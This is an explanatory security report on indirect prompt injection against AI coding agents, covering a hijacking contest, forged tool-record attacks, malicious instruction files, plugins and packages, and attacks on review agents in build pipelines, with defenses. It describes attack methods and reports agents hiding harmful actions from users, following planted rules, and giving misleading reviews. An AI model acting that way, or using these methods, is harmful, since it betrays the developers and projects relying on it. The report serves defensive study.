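*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public contest in which participants competed to hijack AI agents for a share of $40,000. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant controlled one piece of text that it would read next, such as a code comment or a pull request description. To win, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as adding a backdoor while fixing a bug. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final message also had to give the user no hint of what had happened.

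The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded less often in coding scenarios (2.51%) than in scenarios where agents used other tools (4.82%) or operated a computer through its screen (3.13%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real agent sessions, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

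Persistence helped attackers more than the low percentages suggest. Successful attacks increased roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Attacks succeeded even against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results.

Attacks that succeeded against strong models often worked against weaker ones too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked against Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same asymmetry. A team that tests a strong model only with attacks that worked on weaker ones may learn very little.

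An earlier US government test had already shown that testing an agent with old attacks can understate its vulnerability. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. It tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from the US and British governments then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded on those tasks 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking environments.

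Those models are old now, and the contest gave attackers advantages that outsiders rarely have. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text, knew which tool call they needed, and could retry without penalty. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

### Why rare attacks can still be dangerous

The census measured how often GitHub items contain a hidden attack (one in 3.3 million), while the contest measured how often attempts to attack a coding agent succeed (2.51%). Attacks can be rare even if agents are easy to attack.

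The average is also a poor estimate for a prominent project. Gemini CLI received four of the 43 attacks between March and August 2026, while millions of other repositories received none.

A single-attempt score also understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, for example by filing a new issue every hour. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2.5% per attempt, 50 attempts would have a 72% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because some goals are much harder than others, so repetition helps less than this formula predicts. When CAISI tried each of five attack tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts at 57% would almost certainly have reached 100%.

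The reason attacks are rare is harder to establish. Attackers may still find stolen passwords and malicious packages easier to use than hidden instructions, or few agents may have held anything worth stealing. Neither reason would protect a project whose agent holds a token that can publish releases.

### Forged details instead of orders

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agent data injection, an attack that plants false facts in a form that the model mistakes for trustworthy information from its own tools. The attack doesn't need to include instructions to the agent, which are what many defenses look for.

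Suppose the maintainer of the date library tells an agent to apply only fixes that another maintainer has recommended. The agent's tool returns each comment as a record with separate fields for the author, the author's role and the text. GitHub fills in the first two, so they are reliable. A stranger controls only the text, but can write it to look like the end of one record and the start of another from a maintainer. An ordinary program would still treat this as one comment, but the model may read it as two and run the command in the fake maintainer's fix, because its user told it to apply fixes that maintainers recommend.

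Choi and colleagues made this attack work against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In a second attack on the same three agents, a pull request description contained a forged tool result that showed harmless code. The agent concluded that it had already inspected the change and tried to merge the actual code, which was malicious. All three agents asked the user for approval by default, but the explanation they displayed was based on the forged information, so the request looked reasonable.

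A forged record can mislead a language model even if its punctuation is wrong, whereas a conventional injection attack on a database needs exactly the right punctuation because a strict program interprets it. In tests on six models with JSON, a common format for structured data, false records misled the models in 31% to 43% of cases. On GPT-5.2, several kinds of wrong punctuation worked about as well as the standard version.

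Choi and colleagues then compared the two kinds of attack in a modified AgentDojo, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. With no added defense, 0.2% of 935 ready-made attacks that gave orders succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 that forged data. The tasks were simulated office work, so the second figure doesn't predict how often a coding agent would fail. But a model that is vulnerable to forged data can look almost immune to prompt injection in a test that covers only orders.

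### Defenses in the model and its input

**Ranking instructions by source.** GPT-5.2's 0.2% attack success rate suggests that training models to favor higher-ranking sources works well against familiar attacks. The quality of the training seems to matter more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attackers in the competition succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. This training doesn't help much with forged data, because it teaches the model to separate instructions from data, while forgery makes unreliable data look reliable.

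**Marking untrusted text.** The harness can put special markers around tool results and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. It can also repeat the user's request after every tool call, another defense that *IterInject* (2026) lists. Both are easy to add and need no access to the model's internals, but they work only if the model complies.

Warnings are especially weak when the planted text looks like part of the agent's task. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who control a running part of the software under development, such as a test server, and can therefore write its error messages. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same malicious text succeeded 2.2% of the time in a static debugging file, 57.8% in a log and 97.8% in an error message that the agent's own action had triggered. General security warnings offered little protection. Explicit bans on certain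 operations worked much better but also made the agents refuse a considerable amount of legitimate work.

**Detecting attacks.** A separate classifier can scan text before it reaches the model. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 35% of the attacks that gave orders and none of those that forged data. A more sensitive detector could still raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because attacks are rare. If it wrongly flagged one harmless item in 10,000, it would raise about 330 false alarms for each attack at the rate in the census. Nakibly and Babo had this problem in their own study, where only 32 of the 1,019 items that a language model labeled as attacks were actually attacks.

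**Stripping hidden text.** Removing HTML comments is easy and stopped every attack in the replay. It also removes the markers, settings and warnings that make up 98% of the AI-directed hidden text in the census. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend stripping hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's own members and bots write. This would be a sensible default for any agent that reads public issues, though it does not stop visible instructions.

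Stripping is hard to extend to forged data because the forgery relies on ordinary punctuation. When Choi and colleagues removed quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted JSON fields, attack success fell to 3% or less, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from above 80% to around 70%, partly because web addresses and file paths need those characters. A gentler method adds a random code that an attacker can't guess to each field name. It cut attack success in the agent test from 49.1% to 28.7% with little loss of usefulness. Most of the remaining attacks inserted a false entry into a list that the agent processed as a whole. Only a strict design that tracks where data came from stopped all the attacks, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

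### The developers' own figures

Model developers now also publish attack success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, at 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. A model's rank in one test doesn't reliably predict how it will behave in another, since Luna had the lowest rate of the three but was the only model that obeyed real attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay.

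Anthropic's figures are lower for coding. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the company's June report on Claude Fable 5, in which attacks that adapt to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's summary, however, described the new models only as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting malicious attacks on agents. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios.

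The setting can matter more than the model. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The newer Opus 4.8 had a 2.09% attack success rate in June, which is worse than Opus 4.6's perfect coding score in February. The test may have become harder between the two reports, so comparisons between models are more reliable within one report than across several.

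None of these figures is for Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### When attackers adapt to the defense

Most published defenses look more effective than they are because their creators tested them against a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker who notices that a filter blocks one wording will try another. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which an automated attacker without access to the model's internals receives a description of the defense, can learn which tool calls the defense blocked, and gets 200 tries per case.

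*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defenses against hidden instructions by having a language model rewrite each attack a small number of times, which takes little effort. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five of the defenses kept the success rate of the standard attacks close to zero, but rewritten attacks succeeded against four of those five. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the exact success rates may not carry over to current agents. Still, because the attacks were easy to rewrite, a vendor's score on a fixed test may overstate how well a defense works.

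Commercial coding agents show the same weakness. Codex and Claude Code resisted several of Fu and colleagues' attacks when the text spelled out a sensitive command or file path, but many of these attacks worked when the researchers rephrased the request as general troubleshooting advice. Overall, the attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code, although both figures apply only when the attacker already controls a service the agent depends on.

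Of the five defenses tested in *AutoDojo*, only Progent held up. It limits the tool calls an agent may make and doesn't try to recognize malicious text. But in Choi and colleagues' test, it let through 22.2% of the forged-data attacks. Progent stopped these attacks when its rules restricted the value the attacker had forged, such as the recipient of a message, but many of its rules left that value unrestricted.

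## Instruction files, plugins, tool servers and packages

An attacker who hides an instruction in a bug report still has to get the model to obey a stranger. The model is more likely to follow a malicious instruction in an instruction file, because the harness presents the whole file as standing guidance for the project. Malicious code in a plugin or package can run without any decision by the model. Training a model to rank sources by trust offers little protection against these attacks, because the developer has already set up the file, plugin or package as trusted.

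Suppose the maintainer of the date library copies a popular instruction file from the web, installs a plugin that drafts release notes, connects a tool server for the issue tracker and lets the agent add a package for time zones. Four outsiders can now influence the agent before it reads any bug reports. NIST's profile lists this kind of risk under Value Chain and Component Integration, but the four components reach the agent in different ways.

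| Component | Who publishes it | Who checks it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The project's contributors, or a stranger whose file the developer copied | Whoever reviews changes to the repository; often nobody, if the file is a copy | At the start of each session in that folder |
| Plugin or skill | Anyone whose repository a marketplace lists | The marketplace's operator, if it reviews entries at all | When an event triggers the plugin's commands, or when the agent loads a skill |
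| Tool server | A software company, a volunteer or the developer's employer | The developer who connects it | At the start of a session, and again with every result it returns |
| Package | Anyone with an account at a package registry | The registry's scanners and the project's reviewers | During installation, or when the program first uses it |

### Instruction files

Many developers copy instruction files instead of writing their own. More than 33,000 GitHub users have starred, or bookmarked, one collection of files for the Cursor editor. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such a file is malicious. They took five files from the collection, paired each with a real open-source project, and inserted one malicious instruction at a time. Their test system, AIShellJack, has 314 of these instructions, covering 70 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog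 of attacker behavior. They then asked the agent to reorganize the project's code according to the file, and logged every command it ran.

When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The researchers compared other combinations of tool and model on a single TypeScript project, where the success rate against Cursor's automatic mode was 83.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both followed fewer of the attack's instructions in GitHub Copilot than in Cursor. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed about three quarters in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot.

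The 84% figure needs some discounting because Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran even part of the intended command. When they checked a sample of the successes by hand, the agent had carried out the whole malicious action in about 90% of them. They also ran each test only once, with all approval requests switched off.

Approval requests might have helped less than expected. In a further test, the inserted text contained an instruction to write the harmful command into the project's source code instead of running it in the terminal. The resulting code contained the malicious pattern in 277 of 314 cases (88.2%). A developer who later starts the program also runs the command, and the agent's permission rules do not apply then.

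The attacks were also crude and depended largely on a heading that presented the command as a compulsory first step. On a subset of 20 instructions, between 15 and 19 succeeded with the heading and at most one succeeded without it. The wording of the developer's request made little difference. A style guide has little reason to tell an agent to run a command before doing anything else, so a person who read the file would probably notice the command.

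These percentages describe products from mid-2025. Liu and colleagues revised the paper in 2026, but the tests used Cursor 1.2.2 and version 1.102 of Microsoft's VS Code editor, and vendors have since replaced both models and changed how their harnesses grant permission. A newer experiment suggests that the weakness remains. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used instruction files to make agents choose the wrong software package, and Cursor's automatic mode did so in 69% to 98% of tasks, depending on the package. This experiment had a different goal and more refined attack text, so the two sets of figures don't show whether agents have become safer.

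Developers can choose which instruction files to copy, but they lose that choice in some build pipelines, where the agent loads the file from an unmerged pull request.

### Plugins and skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. A plugin is a bundle that can contain skills, extra commands, tool server definitions and hooks, according to JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings*. A hook is a shell command that the harness runs at a specified event, such as the start of a session, regardless of the model's output.

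Red Hat (2026) gives three reasons why plugins for Claude Code are risky. They run outside any sandbox, with all of the user's permissions. A user who reinstalls a plugin without pinning its version gets whatever the repository contains at that moment. And although the user agrees only to the installation, that approval covers a whole chain in which a skill can call a command, the command can call a script, and the script can call a tool server.

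Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary widely. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarizes two surveys. The security company Snyk found at least one critical problem in about 13.4% of the skills it examined. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600. Both results can be right because Snyk's critical problems included careless mistakes, such as leaving passwords in a file. One attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157 malicious skills, mostly by imitating known brands.

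One in 600 is still far more than the one in 3.3 million GitHub items that carried a hidden attack in Nakibly and Babo's census, though the methods differ too much for a close comparison. In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers placed many malicious skills on a marketplace. The skills contained instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole browser passwords, SSH keys (which open remote computers) and cryptocurrency wallets. Trent notes that traditional scanners often miss such skills because the harmful part is ordinary prose.

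Attackers can sometimes hijack an existing skill instead of publishing their own. *Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, reports that 925 skills in use on 134,000 agents were open to hijacking through the repositories behind them. AIR sells a vetted marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, so it benefits from alarm about open marketplaces. But the underlying problem is familiar from other software, where people review a component once and its owner can change it afterward.

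### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces try to prevent plugins from changing after review by pinning each one to the version they reviewed. They identify that version by its hash, a string calculated from the content, so any change to the content produces a different string. Git, which stores most projects' histories, gives every saved version a 40-character hash. If the marketplace lists that hash, the agent should install only the reviewed code.

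On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it called Plugin4Shell in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it. Git lets a repository's owner give other versions names that look like a hash, so a request for the reviewed code could return different code. The agent would then report a normal installation at the pinned version.

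The attack requires control of the plugin's repository, which an attacker can have as a dishonest author, through a stolen account, or after the project changes hands. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin installed months ago could turn malicious without the user clicking anything. Reviewing and pinning plugins did not reduce a company's exposure.

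*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed version with the pinned one and stops if they differ. Every agent needs this check, because a marketplace can't verify what is installed on the user's disk. A marketplace can refuse plugins from hosting sites that allow hash-like names, but this doesn't help with Gemini CLI, where the attack used a different name.

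AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on September 27.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, dated June 16, but the release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 and listed the new check in its changelog |
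| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix at disclosure, and Digital Matters found none in the changelogs |
| Gemini CLI | Google won't fix it because it is retiring the tool, and moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

As of September 18, none of the four vendors had published an advisory about the flaw, and it had no CVE number, the public identifier that security scanners use to recognize outdated software. Because the fix was made quietly, a company that relies on those scanners or on release notes would have had no sign that an old copy of Claude Code needed replacing. Digital Matters points out that GitHub's documentation for Copilot described pinned installations as immune to this kind of change.

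### Tool servers

The model needs a description of each function on a tool server to use it. The server's author writes these descriptions, and they enter the context even if the agent never calls the tool. A server on the developer's machine is also a program with its own access, and JFrog notes that these servers often hold credentials.

Remote tool servers are harder to check. Their operator can change a tool's description or function at any time without a new version being installed on the developer's machine, so the developer cannot pin the version they reviewed. A review therefore covers only how the server behaved at the time.

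A tool server can expose the agent even when the server's author is honest. In July 2025, Cursor fixed a flaw that the research group Aim Labs had named CurXecute, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. When Cursor used a tool server that fetched outside data, an attacker who could write some of that data could redirect the agent and run commands with the developer's permissions (The Hacker News, 2025). The fix came in Cursor 1.3, one version after the one Liu and colleagues tested.

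To vet the issue tracker's server, the date library's maintainer would therefore have to decide whether to trust the company that wrote it and also find out who can write the text it returns, which for a public issue tracker is anybody.

### Packages and invented names

Anyone can publish on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, or PyPI, the one for Python, and attackers have long published malicious packages there under names that resemble popular ones. A coding agent's model often picks the package, and sometimes installs it before anyone has looked at the name. Tencent (2026) calls the supply chain risks from such choices "ghost dependencies" and found them throughout its tests of popular coding tools. Skills can also influence the choice. SentinelOne warns that some marketplace skills manage a project's packages with high privileges while giving the user little idea of where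 the packages come from.

Trent describes a case from September 2026 that the security firm Mandiant investigated. An attacker took over an active coding assistant session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned PyPI package. Once installed, the package stole GitHub tokens, other secrets and source code. The attacker then released a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spread through roughly 100 of the company's internal repositories.

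Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, because they produce statistically plausible text and a plausible package name can be wrong. Normally the mistake is harmless, because the installation fails and the developer looks for another package. But an attacker can collect names that models tend to invent and register packages containing malicious code under those names. The installation then succeeds, so no error message reveals the mistake. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

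An attacker who registers package names that a model might invent has to guess those names. Wang and colleagues instead chose the name themselves and planted it in an instruction file. They built harmless stand-ins for ten real Python packages, gave each a slightly altered name and put them on a private copy of PyPI. A language model then rewrote the planted instruction over 20 rounds, keeping the versions that most often made a test agent mention the stand-in. An attack counted as fully successful only if the agent's program ran and executed the stand-in's code.

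The main tests used OpenHands, an open-source agent, with five models with public weights. On average, 79% of the programs imported the stand-in and 68% also ran its code. The researchers had tuned the attack on the same agent and model they tested it on, which favors the attacker. They then tuned the attack text once, on OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B, and reused it against other agents and models. This covered 13 models and eight agents in all.

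| Agent and model | Tasks in which the program imported the stand-in, across five packages |
|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5.5 | 39% to 98% |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 81% to 96% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75% to 94% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 31% to 59% |

In OpenHands, more capable models were generally easier to attack. Wang and colleagues think this is because stronger models follow instructions more faithfully. If so, training a model to follow its user's guidance helps the attacker when that guidance is malicious. Popular packages were harder to replace, perhaps because models have often seen them used correctly, but five packages are too few to be sure.

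Real projects may be safer than the averages suggest, because most of the tasks were to write a short program from scratch. Of the 43 tasks that involved reorganizing an existing project, only 18.6% ended with the stand-in in the code. The researchers suggest that the planted text has less influence when the context also contains a lot of source code. All the agents ran without asking for approval.

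The researchers also read Claude Code's full records for 87 tasks that called for NumPy, a mathematics package. The attack succeeded in 27. In 22 of those, the agent restated the planted rule and followed it as project policy, and in three it recognized the text as an attack but complied anyway. It refused out of suspicion in 16 tasks. In 33 others, it tried the stand-in first and went back to NumPy only because the stand-in wasn't installed and caused an error. In total, the agent initially chose the wrong package in 60 of the 87 tasks.

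Prompt injection detectors were not much help when Wang and colleagues ran five of them on 100 harmless instruction files and 100 with the attack inserted.

| Detector | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

Instruction files consist of orders to an agent, so a detector that looks for such orders has little basis for telling malicious files from harmless ones. PromptArmor caught the most attacks but also flagged a third of the harmless files, so developers would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

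Asking a coding agent to inspect a suspicious package can itself trigger an attack. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack in which the user only has to ask Claude Code or Codex to check an outside library for vulnerabilities. Text planted in the library could then take over the agent and run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The attack applied to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so models newer than those of 2025 are also at risk. An agent that inspects suspicious packages should run in a sandbox with no credentials.

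### Two poisoned releases in 2025

In July 2025, an attacker added an instruction to the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code that directed the coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released it to users in version 1.84.0. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the attacker got in through a GitHub token with overly broad permissions in the project's build configuration. Amazon also reported that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so customers lost nothing. Amazon revoked the token and released a clean version, 1.85.0, about a week after 1.84.0.

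Users could hardly have avoided this by being careful. The extension came from the right company, through the official marketplace, as a normal update.

Nx is a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects. On August 26, 2025, an attacker used a stolen publishing token to put malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm. According to the maintainers' advisory, a script ran as soon as someone installed one of them. It searched the machine for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then posted what it found in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. npm removed the malicious versions within hours.

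The script was unusual in using the developer's own coding agent to search. If it found Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q's command-line agent on the machine, it started the agent with permission prompts switched off and asked it in plain English to look for files likely to hold secrets. The attacker did not need to trick a model with planted text, because a program running under the developer's account can start the agent as easily as the developer can. Malware scanners may also be less likely to notice a request in English than code that opens password files.

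Pillar Security describes a 2026 attack that used the same idea. Someone who had taken over an open-source project published a malicious editor extension designed to have local coding agents collect sensitive information and send it out. According to Trent, malware related to the Shai-Hulud worm also adds its own hooks to Claude Code's settings, so it starts with each new session even after the developer has removed the package that installed it.

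### Which controls would have helped

Reviewing instruction files like source code takes little effort and would stop the cruder attacks. A project can require a named maintainer to approve every change to its instruction files, agent settings and list of plugins, and it can keep a copy of any borrowed file in the repository so that later edits show up as changes. Reviewers should read the raw text, including any hidden comments. They would probably catch an instruction to run a command before doing anything else, but a sentence recommending one package over another looks much more like ordinary policy, so they also need to look up any package name they don't recognize. This is tedious with long files, so it helps to keep them short.

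Pinning a component to a hash works only if the agent checks the component against that hash, as Plugin4Shell showed. For plugins, this means running a patched version of the agent, or turning off automatic plugin updates where no patch exists. A stricter tool could record a hash of every file at review and check the files against those hashes before each session, which would also catch changes made on disk. But a matching hash proves only that the code is unchanged, not who wrote it or whether the first reviewer missed something. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that attackers have exploited this gap in GitHub's build pipelines to disguise malicious changes.

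A digital signature also identifies the publisher. It would expose a copy that someone had altered on the way to the user, or a plugin from an impostor. It would not have exposed the tampered version of Amazon Q, because Amazon itself released it.

Lockfiles apply the same idea to packages by listing the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with its hash, so that each installation produces the same result. A project whose lockfile named an older Nx version would not have received the malicious versions through a normal installation from that file. But the protection ends when someone changes the lockfile, which agents do routinely. If an agent adds a package whose name it invented, and an attacker has registered that name, the tools will record the hash of the attacker's package. New lockfile entries therefore deserve human review even when the rest of the change is trivial.

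An approved registry is the stronger control against invented package names. The company runs its own registry, which offers only packages that someone has accepted, and blocks the agent from installing anything from elsewhere. A made-up name then fails to install, even if someone has registered it on PyPI. The 33 tasks in which Claude Code gave up on the stand-in and returned to NumPy suggest that agents can often recover from such a failure by themselves. However, approving packages takes work, and a slow process will tempt developers to bypass it. The same approach can work for plugins and tool servers, although a registry can't prevent a remote server from changing its behavior after approval.

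The simplest measure may be to refuse any version less than a few days old, which gives other people and the registry's scanners the first chance to discover whether it is malicious. A one-day delay would have been enough for Nx but not for Amazon Q, where the bad version was available for about a week. Even an hour can matter. Trent reports that one of Anthropic's models published a malicious package during a test, and that it ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour before PyPI removed it. The delay should apply to each new version, not only to new packages, because a patient attacker can register an invented name and leave it untouched for months.

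Waiting also delays fixes. A company that held back every update for two weeks would have kept the Plugin4Shell flaw in Claude Code two weeks longer. Nobody there would have known to make an exception, because the release notes contained nothing about the flaw. It makes more sense to delay plugins and packages by default but install updates to the agent itself promptly.

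## Agents that run automatically in build pipelines

Some projects have an agent review every pull request automatically, and a pull request can include a new version of the agent's instruction file.

The setup is common on GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, which runs whatever a project's workflow files specify. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub's code that found about 30,300 workflow files mentioning Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 mentioning OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 mentioning Google's Gemini CLI Action. The search doesn't show how many of these files start an agent on a stranger's contribution without a maintainer's approval, which is the situation the paper tested.

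### What happens when a stranger opens a pull request

Suppose the date library has a review agent and a stranger proposes a fix.

1. Opening the pull request triggers the workflow. GitHub offers two triggers for this. With `pull_request`, a contribution from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository) gets no access to the project's secrets. With `pull_request_target`, the workflow can use them. A project that wants automatic reviews of outside work has a reason to choose the riskier trigger, because the agent needs a secret key to call its model.
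2. A standard component called actions/checkout copies the code to the pipeline's machine. In the review workflows that the researchers attacked, the copy includes the stranger's changes.
3. By default, the same component stores the workflow's GitHub token in the copied folder so that later steps can use it. Any program that can read the whole folder can read the token.
4. The harness starts in that folder and loads any instruction file it finds there, before the agent looks at the contribution. If the stranger added or edited the file, the agent gets the stranger's version.
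5. The agent reads the description and the code, may run commands, and posts a comment or an approval. A stolen token can leak through a public comment.

### Why an unmerged instruction file gets more trust

The stranger could also put instructions in the pull request's description, but models have become fairly good at refusing those. The workflow inserts the description into the agent's task as part of the material to review, whereas the instruction file is loaded earlier and looks like the project's own policy. Anthropic's action, for example, includes an instruction to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. Whatever label the harness gives the file, the model cannot detect that it came from the person whose work it is reviewing.

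Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attacks on five workflows for four providers' agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, an open-source coding agent. They used the vendors' example workflows but switched Gemini's to a riskier trigger. For each run, their software created a real repository, submitted the attack, let GitHub execute the workflow and checked for effects such as a token appearing in a comment. They tested 23 combinations of attack and workflow, running each five times, and 15 of the combinations worked. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as highly severe.

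The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. It leaves out the tests on Cline and an attack that only runs up costs.

| Model | Attacks in a description or issue | Attacks in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
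| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

In one comparison, an instruction to recover the project's key for Google's models failed in all five runs on each Gemini model when it was in the description, but the same instruction succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, although older models from the same companies had complied. The experiment can't establish whether the difference is due to greater ability, different training or something in the system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, complied with both, so a project can't count on a model upgrade to solve the problem. All of these models now have successors.

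Even Opus 4.7 was vulnerable to the attack that runs up costs. A pull request with a maximum-length description and a request for a very long answer cost the repository's owner $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused, while the attacker paid nothing. A hundred such pull requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111, so the attack is more of a nuisance than a serious threat.

Claude Code also followed a malicious CLAUDE.md in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face, which host code as GitHub does. On Hugging Face, token theft through the description worked in all five runs, but the same text failed every time on the other platforms. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the description from the project's own instructions.

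A current version of Anthropic's action may already block the simplest of these attacks. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a related flaw in which a pull request could define a new tool server to run the attacker's code. Since version 1.0.74, the action has restored such settings from the base branch, the project's own version of the code. *fix* (mahangu, 2026), a change that a GitHub user proposed in April, shows that the action was by then also restoring the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder, but not those in subfolders. Projects that start Claude Code directly, as the GitLab test did, don't get this protection from the action.

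### A review that overlooks one flaw

If an attacker can make the reviewing agent overlook bad code, they can get that code into a project without stealing a token.

In the example that Isbarov and colleagues tested, a pull request adds protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request to another site. The usual protection is a token that the hostile site doesn't know. The new code checks this token with an ordinary comparison, which can stop at the first wrong character. An attacker who measures response times precisely enough may be able to work out the token piece by piece. A comment in the malicious file falsely claims that the check takes the same time for every wrong guess, as safe code would.

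The pull request also adds a CLAUDE.md whose section on review scope tells the agent not to flag comparison operators in security code because a separate security team reviews those modules. Claude complies, describing the token comparison as appropriate and raising only issues unrelated to security. When the researchers submit the code without the CLAUDE.md, Claude reports the flaw.

A maintainer who reads the manipulated review has little reason to suspect it, because large projects do divide reviews between teams and the agent has clearly read the code. The best clue is the new CLAUDE.md in the list of changed files. Permission rules don't help, because the agent does nothing forbidden and only leaves out a sentence it would otherwise have written. Preventing the agent from merging changes on its own doesn't restore that sentence either, and a busy maintainer may merge the code because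 the review lists no problems.

### How certain the results are

On GitHub, every combination of attack, workflow and model gave the same result in all five runs. Five runs can easily miss an attack that works only some of the time, so these results are less conclusive than they look.

Isbarov and colleagues express this uncertainty with the Wilson score interval. For *n* runs without a success, its upper limit is *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With five runs, the limit is 43%. If all five runs succeed, the true rate could be as low as 57%. It would take more than 90 runs without a success to bring the upper limit below 4%.

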